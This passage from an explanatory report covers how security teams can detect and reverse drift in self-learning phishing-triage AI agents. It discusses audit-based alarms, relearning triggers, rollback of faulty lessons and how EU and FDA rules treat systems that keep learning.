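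| Emails audited per week | Misses in four weeks that set off the alarm | Healthy agent sets it off | Drifted agent sets it off | Auditors' time per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3 | 2% | 44% | 6 hours |
| 300 | 4 | 4% | 72% | 12 hours |
| 300 | 3 | 13% | 87% | 12 hours |
| 600 | 6 | 4% | 92% | 24 hours |

Lowering the threshold from four to three requires no extra reading, but it raises the number of false alarms from about one every two years to between one and two a year. The change is worthwhile if the team can investigate an alarm in a day or two, but not if each alarm suspends auto-closing for weeks. Doubling the audit improves detection without adding false alarms, but it takes 12 more hours a week.

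The alarm is slow even when it works. With 300 emails a week and a threshold of four, the drifted agent will miss about 55 threats on average before the team acts. Gradual drift takes longer to detect. In the invented example of a year of one-sided corrections, the agent was missing 28 threats a month by the six-month mark. At that rate, it would have only about a 45% chance of setting off the alarm in any four weeks.

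These figures are also based on perfect auditors. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts who saw no verdicts recognised 83% of the threats that the agent had marked harmless. At that rate, the chance of detecting the drifted agent falls from 72% to 58%. The same analysts wrongly suspected 35% of the harmless emails, a rate that would produce about 105 false suspicions in each weekly audit. A second person has to confirm each suspected miss before it counts, or the alarm will go off every week.

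The alarm counts missed threats, which depend on both the agent's recall and the number of attacks. If attackers sent twice as many phishing emails and the healthy agent caught the usual 95%, the alarm would still go off 23% of the time. The team should check whether the number of threats the agent caught has also doubled. If it has, the agent's recall has probably stayed the same, although the firm now faces twice as many missed threats.

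### What should make an agent relearn

Chen and colleagues propose two triggers for rerunning REFINE once its skill is in use. The safety trigger starts relearning immediately if people check a sample of auto-closed alerts and find even one missed threat. The timeliness trigger starts it when live accuracy falls by a statistically significant amount, such as more than two standard deviations below the recent average. This second trigger is meant to catch an outdated skill before anyone confirms a missed threat. Their experiments didn't test either trigger.

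The safety trigger fits REFINE's rule that a skill must not miss any threat in its 100 training alerts, but no real agent is likely to catch every threat indefinitely. With 300 audited emails a week, healthy version A would set off the trigger in about one week out of four. Each relearning would replace a skill that works well with one that may have new faults. The trigger also goes off less often when people check fewer emails. With the same agent, a team that audited only 30 emails a week would see it go off in about 3% of weeks. Chen and colleagues don't specify a sample size.

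Separating investigation from relearning would work better. The team should investigate every confirmed miss immediately, since an attacker may already be inside the network. It should wait for the four-week alarm before rebuilding anything, unless the investigation finds a faulty lesson.

The timeliness trigger is useful for a different kind of drift. It would quickly detect the credential-theft skill's many false alarms, but probably not the change from version A to version B, because precision on the emails that analysts review rises slightly. Chen and colleagues suggest that a team could instead monitor the share of alerts the agent closes, but that share also rises, from 97.6% to 98.0%.

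### Rebuilding from recent cases or adding to old ones

When either trigger goes off, REFINE discards the old skill and builds a new one from the latest alerts, so that outdated verdicts don't carry over. ACE instead keeps adding rules to its playbook.

Rebuilding also keeps the guidance short. REFINE's skills were about 4,100 to 7,600 tokens long, while ACE's playbooks ran from about 18,000 to 58,000. An analyst can read the shorter text in one sitting, and the agent has less to process with every alert. Chen and colleagues also attribute ACE's weaker results on later alerts to the length of its playbooks. But ACE was more accurate than REFINE on three of the four types of later alert, and its recall may have been lower because it has no recall requirement. The experiment didn't put either method through several rounds of relearning, so it doesn't show which would work better over time.

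Rebuilding a skill can make it lose the ability to recognise rare attacks. If an attack occurs once a year on average, there is a 78% chance that a three-month window contains no example of it. The test on recent alerts then won't reveal the loss. Accumulated rules preserve knowledge of rare attacks, but they also include every rule that has since become wrong.

The labels may also be wrong, because REFINE would take its new cases from the organisation's records, which include unchecked verdicts once an agent closes alerts by itself. After a month of version B, the records would list only 160 of the 200 threats. A new skill could catch all 160 and pass the recall gate, but still miss the other 40. Chen and colleagues don't explain how they would label alerts that the agent had closed. A team that rebuilds should use only cases that people have judged, including its audit samples.

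A reasonable compromise is to write the new skill from recent cases and also test it on old attacks that someone has confirmed still deserve escalation, such as a fake sign-in page from two years ago.

Lam and colleagues propose keeping both a memory that the agent can rewrite and a log of the original observations that it can only add to. The system periodically checks the memory against the log and corrects or rolls back whatever has changed meaning. If each rewrite adds at most ε of error, the error can reach T × ε after T rewrites. Checking every N rewrites keeps it below roughly N × ε, provided each check restores the meaning almost completely. If the agent rewrites its memory weekly and the system checks it every four weeks, the limit after a year is about 4ε instead of 52ε.

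This remains a proposal, and it protects against only one cause of drift. The log could show that a summary had dropped the contract from the benefits lesson, but not that the contract had since ended. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that strict checks against old information may block legitimate updates, such as a user's new address.

### Reversing a bad change

When the team confirms that an agent has drifted, it should stop the agent from auto-closing alerts, if possible only those of the affected type, before looking for the cause, because the agent may be closing alerts about real attacks. Administrators of Microsoft's agent can pause it entirely or switch off individual alert types, but the documentation doesn't describe a setting that lets the agent keep giving verdicts while leaving every alert open.

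If a team stopped the agent in the worked example, analysts would need about 400 hours to read the month's 10,000 reported emails, so the team needs a fallback, such as an earlier version that passed its tests. Microsoft's software has a built-in rule that resolves user-reported emails automatically, which customers have to disable before the agent can triage them. A team facing a sudden backlog might be tempted to turn that rule back on, which would shrink the queue without a person or the agent reading the emails.

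The team then needs to find the lesson or version responsible. If results on the reference set got worse, the team can look for the date they changed and compare it with the record of new lessons, skills and models. If they didn't, the missed emails are the best clue. When there are many suspect lessons, the team can switch off half of them in a test copy, rerun the missed cases, and keep halving whichever group causes the error. With 64 lessons this takes six rounds, if only one lesson is at fault.

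Microsoft's controls make that search difficult. As of May 2026, a security administrator could reject lessons only one at a time, and the documentation describes neither a test copy nor a way to reinstate a rejected lesson. The team can look for the lessons most likely to be at fault on the feedback page, which lists each lesson with the alert that prompted it. Rejected lessons stay on the page for auditing, but the agent stops using them.

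Removing the agent and starting again deletes the good lessons along with the bad. The history of triaged incidents survives, so the team could still see what the agent decided, but they would lose the lessons that might explain why. Anyone who plans to remove the agent should copy the feedback page first.

Rejecting a lesson changes only future verdicts, so the team also has to re-examine the alerts the agent closed while the lesson was in use. For the benefits lesson, that means every closed email from the old provider's domain since the contract ended. If a whole version was at fault, the team can run the earlier version on everything it closed. Suppose version A would have caught every threat that B caught. Of the 9,800 emails B closed, A would then escalate 30 threats and between 10 and 50 harmless emails. Analysts could read all of these in about three hours. Both versions would still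 miss ten threats, and phishing pages that have since gone offline may be harder to recognise.

Reopening these alerts also starts an investigation into whether anyone clicked a link or gave away a password. The team should correct the recorded verdicts so that a later rebuild doesn't learn from the errors. Agents that write their own memories need another check, because they may have stored conclusions drawn from the wrong verdicts that would remain after the original lesson is removed.

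If a change to the agent caused the fault, the team can then restore an earlier version. If the world changed instead, no earlier version will be right and somebody has to write new guidance. Either way, the fix should pass the same tests as any other change before auto-closing resumes. The next four weeks of audits provide a further check. An agent still as bad as version B would miss at most one in 1,200 emails only about 4% of the time, while one as good as version A would do so about 65% of the time.

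### Rules for systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has two provisions for systems that it classes as high-risk and that continue to learn after release. One of them, in Article 15 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. An agent that learns from records of its own unchecked verdicts would create such a loop.

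The other provision concerns changes that a developer plans in advance. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, and must pass another after any substantial modification. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes to a learning system don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Datadog's automatic memories fit that description well. It is less clear whether Microsoft's lessons do, since a person must approve each one.

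The main requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as critical infrastructure and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 15 is among the postponed rules. Article 43 is in a part of the Act not named in the postponement, but it probably has little effect until there are requirements to assess systems against. Most systems on the market before these dates will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

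Ordinary security triage is probably not high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the relevant Annex III category, which covers safety components of critical infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the draft, explains that AI used solely for cybersecurity falls outside this category, though it could still be high-risk for another reason, such as being part of a regulated product. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, reads the draft the same way.

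That answer could change, because the guidelines were still a draft in May 2026 and the European Union changed the definition of a safety component in July. The definition now centres on risks to the health and safety of people or property. Annex III also includes some uses of AI in managing workers, so an agent that monitors employees for insider risk is more likely to be covered than one that sorts reported emails. Cuatrecasas adds that a system in a listed category can't use the Act's exemptions if it profiles people.

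The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to planned changes in medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

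A SOC could write a similar short plan for its own agent, though no law requires it. The plan might let analysts add lessons about named senders after a replay, require all four stages of testing for a new skill or model, and suspend auto-closing after four confirmed misses in four weeks. Anything outside the plan, such as letting the agent lock accounts, would need a separate decision from the manager responsible for the risk.
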